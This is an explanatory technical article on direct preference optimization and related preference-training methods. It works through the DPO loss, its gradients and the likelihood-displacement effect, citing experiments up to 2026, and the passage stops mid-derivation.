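# Does preference training teach language models mainly what to avoid?

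## How preference training works and what the claim could mean

Preference training is one of the later stages in building a chat model. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions and collect pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better answer in each pair as the *chosen answer*, and the other becomes the *rejected answer*. The prompt and its two marked answers form a *preference pair*. Training then increases the probability that the model gives the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The best-known method of this kind, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), dates from 2023, and many variants have followed.

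A preference pair, which consists of a better and a worse answer, seems to teach a model both what to write and what to avoid. According to several analyses, though, training mostly discourages the worse answer and does little to reinforce the better one. People mean different things by this claim, and some of them can be true while others are false. Telling them apart takes a little mathematics, starting with how a model assigns a probability to an answer.

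### Probabilities of tokens and of answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a *logit* for each token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

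If we now lower the third logit from 0 to −2 and leave the other two unchanged, the third token's probability drops to 0.01, and the first two rise to 0.72 and 0.27 because the probabilities must sum to one. Lowering one output's probability therefore raises the probability of others, and much of the argument about preference training is about which outputs gain.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and an answer of 200 tokens at 0.7 each has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum that is easier to compute and differentiate. The 200-token answer has a log-probability of about −71.

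A change in log-probability corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A drop of 1 means the probability has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, and a drop of 5 by a factor of about 150, whatever the starting probability. Large drops can therefore be misleading. An answer that falls from 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁴¹ has dropped by about 23 in log-probability, but no user would see it before or after training.

### From imitation to preferences

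The simplest way to change what a model writes is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer supplies example answers, and training minimises the average of

−log π(y|x),

where x is the prompt, y the example answer, and π the *policy*, meaning the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Each step raises the probability of some given output, which makes it a *positive update*. Other answers lose probability only because the total stays at one. SFT has no means of marking an answer as bad; for that a method needs a *negative update*, a step that lowers the probability of a particular output.

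Comparisons supply the material for both kinds of update, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a model answer themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older way of using comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a pipeline of three phases. SFT comes first. In the second phase the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, people pick the better one, and the developer trains a separate *reward model* that gives every answer a score r(x, y). The usual assumption behind the training, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

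probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being preferred. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, its probability is 88%. Training minimises −log σ of the gap between the scores. This loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

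In the third phase, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The later GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group average. Both are *on-policy* methods, meaning they train the model on answers it has just produced. Answers from another model, a person or an old dataset are *off-policy*.

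Left to itself, this phase would chase the reward model's errors. The objective therefore has a second term:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and the number β sets how strongly training penalizes it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

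### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO gets rid of both the reward model and the sampling. Its starting point is that the objective just given has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The best policy is the reference model with every answer reweighted by its reward. With β at 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7; with β at 0.1, by about 22,000. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, but nobody can compute it because it sums over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z term, which is the same for both answers, cancels. The result depends only on β and the probabilities of the two answers under the best policy and the reference model.

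Write m for the *margin*:

m = ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − ( log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x) ).

The first bracket is how far the chosen answer has risen since training began, and the second is how far the rejected answer has risen; either can be negative. The DPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ( β · m ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. A large β holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further. There is no separate term for drift on answers outside the pair. The KL penalty survives only in the choice of β and in the comparison with π_ref.

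To see what a training step does, differentiate. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out:

∇L = −β · σ(−β · m) · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ).

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which is up for the chosen answer's log-probability and down for the rejected one's. A single weight, σ(−βm), multiplies both halves. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the weight is one half for every pair. The weight falls to 0.12 when βm reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 for a pair that has gone equally far in the wrong direction, with βm at −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

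They also give the natural interpretation of this formula, that the gradient increases the likelihood of the chosen answer and decreases that of the rejected one. This correctly describes each term on its own, but it does not reliably predict where the two probabilities end up, because both answers depend on the same parameters and changing the probability of one also changes that of the other.

The loss itself would not register the difference. Take a prompt for which the reference model gives 0.40 to the chosen answer, 0.40 to the rejected answer and 0.20 to everything else, and set β to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Here are four places where training might end:

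| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Chosen answer stays put | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Chosen answer halves | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Chosen answer nearly vanishes | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.959 | 0.02 |

In the three outcomes with a loss of 0.22, the chosen answer is four times as probable as the rejected one, so the margin is the same (log 4, or about 1.39), and so is the weight on the next step. In the outcome with the lowest loss, the model has almost stopped giving the chosen answer and does something else 96% of the time. Whether that is a disaster depends entirely on what it does instead, which the pair doesn't specify.

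The indifference comes from the reward model, where it was harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards, so when both answers in a pair shift downward, probability has moved to answers outside the pair. If the data compared every possible answer with every other, the comparisons would determine the probabilities, because they must sum to one. But a real dataset typically has only two of the astronomically many possible answers to each prompt.

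*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese family of open models, describes DPO as "increasing the relative likelihood of the preferred response". The word "relative" is accurate, because the loss can improve while the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. This happens in real training runs, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

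### Where these methods stand in 2026

DPO was most prominent in 2023 and 2024. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the standard open recipe to 2024: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning central. After that, Timbers says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes, and preferences become part of the reward.

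A current example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), which describes two models. The larger model goes through SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and RLHF. It then writes its own answers and is trained on them, with several specialist teacher models supplying the target probabilities. The smaller model gets only SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

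Developers outside the frontier still use DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), also from October, applies it after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter model trains first on a fixed set of pairs and then with *online DPO*, which builds pairs from the model's own new answers. The 8-billion-parameter model gets only online DPO. LLM-jp-4 and the Arabic-centred family in *Jais 2* (2026) both use DPO straight after SFT, the latter with over 200,000 pairs.

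Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He guesses that it helps most when the SFT data come from a mix of other models and leave flaws to correct. Timbers is less sure that the leading labs dropped DPO because of the evidence, and suspects that fashion played a part. The move away from DPO affects the question of what preference training teaches less than one might expect, because PPO and GRPO also lower the probability of answers that score badly. The relative contributions of positive and negative updates are as open a question for those methods as for DPO.

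### Four readings of "mainly what to avoid"

One version of the claim is that the loss itself pushes harder on the rejected answer than on the chosen one. Whether it does depends on how the gradient is taken. The gradient above is taken with respect to log-probabilities, and a single weight multiplies both halves, so the two pushes are equal. If the gradient is taken with respect to the probabilities themselves, each half is also multiplied by one over the answer's probability, which makes the push larger on whichever answer is less likely. Feng and colleagues (2024) used this second gradient to argue that the loss is lopsided. Both calculations are correct, but it remains to be settled which one describes the force on a real network.

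A claim about movement is different and easier to check. The test is which answer's log-probability changes more during training. Even in the most favourable row of the table, where the chosen answer's probability climbs from 0.40 to 0.60, its log-probability rises by 0.41 while the rejected answer's falls by 0.98. By this measure the model has moved mainly away from the rejected answer, yet it now gives the chosen one most of the time. Changes in log-probability are weak evidence about behaviour, especially for long answers that the model would hardly ever have written.

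The claim could also mean that the improvement from preference training comes mainly from the rejected answers. Testing this requires experiments that vary one side at a time, either by removing the positive or negative half of the update, or by improving only the chosen answers or changing only the rejected ones. The results need not favour the rejected side. For instance, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the quality of the rejected ones.

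Preference training usually follows SFT, sometimes on the same chosen answers. Where no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the chosen answers. If the chosen answers then seem to add little during preference training, one possible reason is that the model had already learned the same things in an earlier stage.

The most consequential reading of the claim concerns prompts unlike the training data. On this reading, training has removed certain bad answers without teaching the model a good policy to replace them. The model must still write something, because softmax always spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible outputs, so its answer to an unfamiliar prompt depends on whatever the earlier model ranked next. The DPO loss allows this outcome but does not guarantee it, since a network can also generalise from the chosen answers.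 Rafailov and colleagues listed generalisation beyond the training distribution among their open questions.

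## Does the loss push harder on the rejected answer?

Several papers from 2024 and 2025 conclude from the DPO loss that it pushes harder on the rejected answer. Most of them differentiate with respect to the answers' probabilities instead of the log-probabilities. Their results would apply to training a network only if training adjusted those probabilities directly, but it adjusts the network's weights.

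### The argument from probabilities

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, begin by dividing each answer's probability by its value under the reference model:

x₁ = π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x),  x₂ = π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x).

Both ratios equal 1 when training starts. If the chosen answer becomes 50% more probable, x₁ is 1.5, and if the rejected answer loses 70% of its probability, x₂ is 0.3. The margin m is log x₁ − log x₂, and putting that into the loss for one pair gives

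L = −log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ) = log(x₁^β + x₂^β) − β · log x₁.

Now differentiate with respect to x₁, holding x₂ fixed:

∂L/∂x₁ = β·x₁^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β) − β/x₁ = −β·x₂^β / ( x₁·(x₁^β + x₂^β) ).

The other ratio, x₂, occurs only in the first term of the loss, so its derivative is simpler:

∂L/∂x₂ = β·x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β).

The signs are as expected, since the loss falls when x₁ rises or x₂ falls. Dividing the size of the first derivative by the size of the second leaves

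|∂L/∂x₁| / |∂L/∂x₂| = x₂/x₁.

Feng and colleagues expect x₁ to rise above 1 during training and x₂ to fall below 1, so this ratio should drop below 1 and eventually approach 0. They interpret the derivatives as speeds and conclude that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer faster than it raises the probability of the chosen one, so a model trained with it easily learns to avoid bad answers but struggles to learn good ones. They also use the derivatives to explain why DPO works poorly after weak supervised fine-tuning. Such a model may start in a region where both answers are improbable and the gradient does not favour the chosen one, or where both are probable and all the gradients are small. Their analysis is purely theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

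Feng and colleagues' result needs fewer assumptions than they make. Since x₂/x₁ equals e⁻ᵐ, it is below one whenever the margin m is positive, even if the chosen answer has become less probable. The larger derivative always belongs to the smaller ratio, which is the rejected answer's during successful training but can also be the chosen answer's. When x₁ is very small and x₂ is large, they find that the gradient raises x₁ quickly and barely changes x₂.

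Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, make a similar argument without dividing by the reference model. If π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss's derivative with respect to π⁻ is π⁺/π⁻ times as large as its derivative with respect to π⁺. As π⁻ approaches zero with β below 1, the chosen answer's derivative shrinks to zero like (π⁻)^β, while the rejected answer's grows without limit like (π⁻)^(β−1). They infer that DPO gradually has less effect on the chosen answers and eventually only suppresses the rejected ones.

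Their demonstration uses a toy policy, a three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten possible answers for each of four prompts. Four of the ten serve as chosen answers, four as rejected answers, and two never appear in the preference data. The chosen and rejected answers all start with probability 0.12. Under DPO, the chosen answers rose and then fell in probability, while the two unseen answers gained. As the probability of the rejected answers approached zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability rose sharply, as the formula predicts.

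Later papers built new losses on this argument. In *SGDPO*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same derivatives and the same ratio x₂/x₁, and try to increase the ratio. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose a variant called Bounded DPO. They attribute the imbalance to the curvature of the logarithm, which is steepest near zero. They note that the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability contains the factor 1/π⁻, and warn of unbounded updates. They also point out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability, as long as it stays above zero.

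### The same loss in other coordinates

When x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the derivative of the loss is about −0.031 for the chosen answer and 0.153 for the rejected one. Raising x₁ by 0.01 would therefore lower the loss by about 0.0003, while lowering x₂ by the same amount would lower it by about 0.0015, five times as much.

But 0.01 is a much larger share of 0.3 than of 1.5. Raising the chosen answer's ratio by 1% of its value lowers the loss by about 0.00046, and so does lowering the rejected answer's ratio by 1%. A 1% change in a probability changes its logarithm by about 0.01, so this compares equal changes in log-probability. Multiplying each derivative by its own ratio gives the derivative with respect to log-probability: −0.031 × 1.5 ≈ −0.046 and 0.153 × 0.3 ≈ 0.046. In general, these two derivatives have size β·σ(−βm) and opposite signs, as in the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues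 published with DPO.

The size of the asymmetry, and even its direction, depends on the variable. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.20. With the same x₁ and x₂, the current probabilities are 0.03 and 0.06, and the derivatives are as follows:

| Variable | Derivative for the chosen answer | Derivative for the rejected answer | Larger |
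|---|---|---|---|
| Probability relative to the reference model | −0.031 | 0.153 | Rejected, by a factor of 5 |
| Probability itself | −1.53 | 0.77 | Chosen, by a factor of 2 |
| Log-probability | −0.046 | 0.046 | Neither |

DPO appears to push harder on the rejected answer in the coordinates that Feng and colleagues use, but harder on the chosen answer in those that Yan and colleagues use, even for the same pair at the same moment of training. The discrepancy can be enormous for whole answers. If the chosen answer's log-probability is 30 lower than the rejected one's, perhaps only because the chosen answer is longer, the derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's probability is about ten trillion times as large as the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's.

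Training changes these variables only indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient of the loss is its derivative with respect to x₁ times the gradient of x₁, plus the corresponding product for x₂. The gradient of x₁ is x₁ · ∇log π(y⁺|x), and its factor x₁ cancels the 1/x₁ in the derivative. The same happens with x₂. The parameter gradient is therefore the same whichever variables one starts from, with the same weight on the chosen-answer and rejected-answer terms.

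Training would go quite differently if gradient descent acted directly on the probabilities rather than on their logarithms. With very small steps on x₁ and x₂, x₁² + x₂² would stay at its starting value of 2. By the time x₂ had fallen to 0.3, x₁ would have reached only 1.38, and it could never pass 1.41. With very small steps on the two log-probabilities, the product x₁ · x₂ would stay at 1, and x₁ would be 3.33 when x₂ reached 0.3. Both models minimise the same loss from the same starting point, but the first learns mainly what to avoid, while the second learns what to prefer and what to avoid equally. A real network follows neither path exactly, because its answers share parameters.

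Reading the derivatives as speeds fails for the same reason. If a step raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.01 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.01, then in the example x₁ gains 0.015 and x₂ loses 0.003. The chosen answer's ratio moves five times as far, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues infer.

A small softmax model that stores one logit for each complete answer to a prompt comes closer to a real network. In this model, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one equals the difference between their logits, because the normalising sum cancels. A DPO step therefore raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the rejected answer's logit by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged, however improbable the rejected answer becomes.

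Two papers work with the parameter gradient and still conclude that the rejected half can dominate. Both write each half as ∇π/π, the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the rejected half becomes extremely large as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) concludes that an answer gets larger updates when its probability is already low. But ∇π/π equals ∇log π, and its numerator shrinks along with its denominator. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), and dividing by p leaves 1 − p. As p drops from 0.09 to one in a million, 1 − p grows only from 0.91 to almost exactly 1, its upper limit.

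Yan and colleagues unintentionally provide more evidence for this objection. They differentiate the loss of an ordinary reward model with respect to the model's two scores, find that the derivatives are equal and opposite, and infer that reward models avoid the problem they found in DPO. However, DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score, so its derivatives with respect to that quantity are also equal and opposite. The contrast arose because they differentiated the two losses with respect to different kinds of variables. They also trained both methods on the same data with Baichuan2-33B, a 33-billion-parameter language model, and the reward model's accuracy at picking the chosen answer improved much more steadily than DPO's. The imbalance in the derivatives cannot be the cause of that difference.

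Zhu and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 9.19% in tests on four models and eight benchmarks. These gains don't show that DPO's loss pushes harder on rejected answers either, because the new loss changes more than the coordinates. It compares each full answer with a random selection of tokens from its opposite, which gives the chosen and rejected halves separate weights. The chosen half can then carry more weight than the rejected one, even in log-probabilities. Shifting weight towards chosen answers can help whether or not the original loss was unbalanced.

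### Measured gradients

The loss could still push harder on the rejected answer, because its equal weights multiply two gradients, ∇log π(y⁺|x) and ∇log π(y⁻|x), that may differ in length. A token that the model predicts with probability 0.95 contributes little, since 1 − p is only 0.05, while an improbable token contributes almost the maximum. If training makes the chosen answer nearly certain and the rejected one very unlikely, the rejected answer's gradient could therefore be longer. We would need to measure how much this matters in a network with billions of parameters.

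Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, computed the gradients of the positive and negative halves separately at checkpoints along several DPO runs. One was an online DPO run on the open model Qwen3-1.7B, with β at 0.1. At each checkpoint they estimated how much each half of the update would raise or lower the probability of the finished model's answers. Early and late in training, the two halves worked against each other and their combined effect was small relative to their separate effects, so the two effects must have been similar in size.

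At β = 0.1, a pair for which βm has reached 2 has a margin of 20, so x₂/x₁ is e⁻²⁰. If that ratio described the forces on the network, the push on the rejected answer would be almost 500 million times as strong as the push on the chosen one. With even a tiny fraction of that imbalance, the positive half could not have cancelled most of the negative half's effect.

The measurement comes from a single training run, and averages over many pairs can hide a few extreme ones. It also compares the halves only by their effect on one set of answers, so one gradient could be much larger than the other in directions that don't affect those answers.

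One result seems to conflict with the other evidence. Yan and colleagues also plotted gradients while training their Baichuan2 models with DPO on pairs sampled from the models themselves, and the gradients for rejected answers rose faster than those for chosen answers. If the curves show derivatives with respect to probability, as the toy model's do, there is no conflict, because the gradients for rejected answers had to rise faster once those answers became improbable enough relative to the chosen ones. If the curves show parameter gradients, the part that pushes down rejected answers did grow faster in those models, perhaps because the tokens of those answers had become so improbable.

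### What is left of the asymmetry

The chosen answer's log-probability can rise only to zero, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. In a case that Cho and colleagues plot, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. With β set to 0.1, the loss drops only from 0.69 to 0.65 if the chosen answer takes all the probability except the rejected answer's 0.1. If the chosen answer instead stays at 0.4 and the rejected one falls to 10⁻¹⁰, the loss drops to 0.12. Most of the available improvement in this case therefore comes from lowering the rejected answer's probability. The upper limit matters most for short answers and for tokens that the model already favours. A 200-token answer with a log-probability of −71 still has a lot of room to rise, at least in theory.

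More importantly, Houliston and colleagues are right that DPO keeps pushing down rejected answers that are already very improbable, although the push weakens instead of growing. The derivative that Yan and colleagues found to be infinite is taken with respect to the rejected answer's probability, π⁻. Multiplying it by π⁻ gives the derivative with respect to log-probability, which becomes proportional to (π⁻)^β and goes to zero. When β is small, the weight shrinks very slowly. If β is 0.1 and the chosen answer's probability doesn't change, the weight starts at 0.50. It is still 0.20 when the rejected answer is a million times less probable than at the start, and 0.09 when it is ten billion times less probable. For almost any practical purpose, the model stopped giving that answer long before then.

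The choice of β makes a large difference. Feng and colleagues put the usual range at 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5, the millionfold drop would have reduced the pair's weight to about 0.001, leaving it almost no further influence on training. At 0.1, the pair keeps changing parameters that the model also uses for other answers.

Because both halves share the weight, lowering the rejected answer's probability also weakens the push on the chosen answer. Suppose a model easily learns to make a rejected answer improbable, perhaps because it has an obvious flaw, and the margin reaches 50 while the chosen answer's probability hasn't moved. With β at 0.1, the weight is then 0.007, about a seventy-fifth of its starting value. The pair now has almost no effect on the model, although the model is no more likely to give the chosen answer than before. The claim that DPO degrades into suppressing rejected answers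 is right in that the loss stops pushing once the margin is wide enough, however it became wide. But by then the push on the rejected answer has faded just as much.

A fading push explains why the chosen answer's probability might stop rising, but not why it would fall. In the softmax model with a separate logit for every answer, that probability can only go up. The late decline in Yan and colleagues' toy network must therefore come from weights shared across answers or prompts, so that lowering one output also lowers another.

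## Why the chosen answer's probability often falls too

In many DPO runs, the chosen and rejected answers both become less probable, and the margin between them grows only because the rejected answer's probability falls further. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training has reduced the loss but the average log-probability of the chosen answers in the dataset is lower than before. They also use the term for a single pair whose chosen answer became less probable.

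A fall in the chosen answer's probability is weaker evidence than it seems that preference training teaches mainly what to avoid. Some of the fall is arithmetic and would also occur in a model that had learned its target perfectly. The rest occurs because different answers share parameters, and its size depends on the model and the data.

### What happens to both probabilities in practice

In early 2024, Pal and colleagues reported in *Smaug* that the chosen answer's probability can fall during preference training. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Pal's team saw this in datasets whose paired answers have a small edit distance, meaning that a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one into the other.

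In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers while training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. When they ran SFT first, the log-probability of both answers fell relative to the reference model while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the chosen answers stayed above their starting level.

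Yuan and colleagues trained two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the same dataset with ten different losses. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell on evaluation prompts. In some other runs, both rose. Whatever the overall trend, the two tended to rise and dip together from step to step, which suggests that something links them.

The chosen answer's probability also falls on pairs that the model has not trained on. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many language models, and on the smaller Capybara dataset. On test pairs, the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell. They also measured perplexity, which is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. After DPO, the perplexity of held-out chosen answers was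 19.0, so the model gave a typical token a probability of about 5%. A modified loss that counts only 95% of the change in the rejected answer's log-probability brought the perplexity to 4.5, or about 22% per token. Over an answer of 200 tokens, that difference would add up to about 290 in log-probability.

More recent measurements show how much the effect varies. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained several models with plain DPO on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs, the log-probability of the chosen answers changed as follows:

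| Model | Dataset | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Anthropic-HH | −11.90 |
| Pythia-410M | UltraFeedback | −7.33 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Anthropic-HH | −6.24 |
| LLaMA-7B | Anthropic-HH | −0.06 |
| LLaMA-7B | UltraFeedback | +1.13 |

With Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the chosen answers became about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, so the margin still grew by 14.45, and the run was very successful as measured by the loss. LLaMA-7B's probabilities hardly changed on the same data. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ so much that size alone cannot explain the pattern.

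Average probabilities could hide chosen answers that become less likely early in training and recover later. To check for this, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked all 92,900 chosen answers in TL;DR while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the chosen answers that had lost probability after the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later one. In a second run, with Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, 94% of such answers lost more probability in the second epoch, but only 36% kept losing it through the fourth.

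The chosen answer's probability can fall whether the model improves or gets worse. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers but raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that another model grades out of 10. Llama 3-8B's score rose from 5.64 to 6.51, and Qwen 2-7B's from 5.88 to 6.88. In Pipano and colleagues' TL;DR run, GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over the starting model's 52% of the time after one epoch, but only 35% of the time after four. The chosen answers' probability had fallen much further by then, although four passes through the data with a very small β (0.01) could also have damaged the model in other ways.

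### The part that arithmetic requires

Suppose we draw answers from the reference model and ask how their log-probability has changed, on average, since training began. By the definition of the KL divergence,

average of ( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ) over answers from π_ref = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the penalty in RLHF, because it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. It is positive once training changes the model's distribution, so answers sampled from the reference model must lose log-probability on average. Rafailov and colleagues use this identity in the 2024 paper to argue that likelihoods should decrease under DPO.

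Now draw two answers to each prompt from the reference model and let someone mark the better one. Each pair contains two draws, so the average changes for chosen and rejected answers satisfy

(average change of chosen) + (average change of rejected) = −2 · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

whoever does the marking. If the chosen answers gain anything on average, the rejected ones must lose more.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and every preference pair contains both. Suppose also that the ideal policy gives the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.2, and that training reaches this policy exactly. The chosen answer's log-probability rises by log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the rejected answer's falls by log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The two changes sum to −0.45, and the KL divergence is half the size of that sum, 0.22. The rejected answer moved about twice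 as far in log-probability, although each probability changed by 0.3. A larger movement of the rejected answer therefore cannot show that the model learned only avoidance. The same difference would appear with PPO or any other method that reached the same policy.

The chosen answers can also fall on average without anything having gone wrong. Write M for the average margin. The average change of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones is M, and their sum is −2 · KL, so

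average change of chosen = M/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π),

average change of rejected = −M/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The chosen answers fall on average whenever the divergence exceeds half the margin. This happens easily when the best answers are rare. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the annotator always marks the better of the two draws (when both draws are the same, either may count as chosen):

| Answer | Before training | After training | Change in log-probability | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
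|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.20 | 19% | 1% |
| Decent | 0.45 | 0.08 | −1.73 | 61% | 29% |
| Bad | 0.45 | 0.02 | −3.11 | 20% | 70% |

After training, the model writes the excellent answer 90% of the time, yet the average log-probability of the chosen answers has fallen by 1.26, and that of the rejected answers by 2.65. Most chosen answers were merely decent, because two draws from the reference model seldom include the excellent one, and a good policy rarely writes a decent answer once it can write an excellent one.

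The identity applies only to fresh draws from the reference model. A network can raise the probability of both answers in a training pair by memorising them. It can also do so when the answers come from other models, as in UltraFeedback, since the reference model might rarely have written either. However, developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. If SFT worked perfectly, the reference model would produce answers with exactly the same distribution as the chosen ones. The identity would then apply to the chosen answers alone, and any later change to the model would lower their average log-probability. This fits the two Pythia runs in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, in which the chosen answers became less likely during DPO when the model had first been through SFT, and stayed more likely than at the start when it had not.

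SFT cannot be the only cause, however, because Razin and colleagues also saw the chosen answer's probability fall in base models without SFT, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

Pipano and colleagues offer a different theoretical argument, based on how DPO's loss is derived. In the standard derivation, the KL penalty covers every answer the model could write. They prove that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The best policy under this objective gives every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its former probability if some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it. Such an answer is likely to exist when the dataset has only two answers per prompt.

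The best policy under the standard objective fits the same preferences, and it need not lower the chosen answer's probability. The loss is the same for both policies, and the proof does not show which one training will approach, a limitation that Pipano and colleagues acknowledge.

We can use normalisation to work out how large the combined fall must be once the policy has moved a certain distance. But to explain why the policy moved so far, or why the chosen answer in a particular pair fell, we have to look at how a training step changes the parameters.

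### How one answer's update moves the other

Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and g⁻ for that of the rejected answer. One DPO step on a single pair changes the parameters by C · (g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the learning rate times β · σ(−βm). For a small step, the change in any answer's log-probability is approximately the inner product of that answer's gradient with the change in the parameters. (The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it is positive when they point in broadly similar directions.) Yuan and colleagues therefore obtain

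change in chosen ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ ),

change in rejected ≈ C · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² ),

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient.

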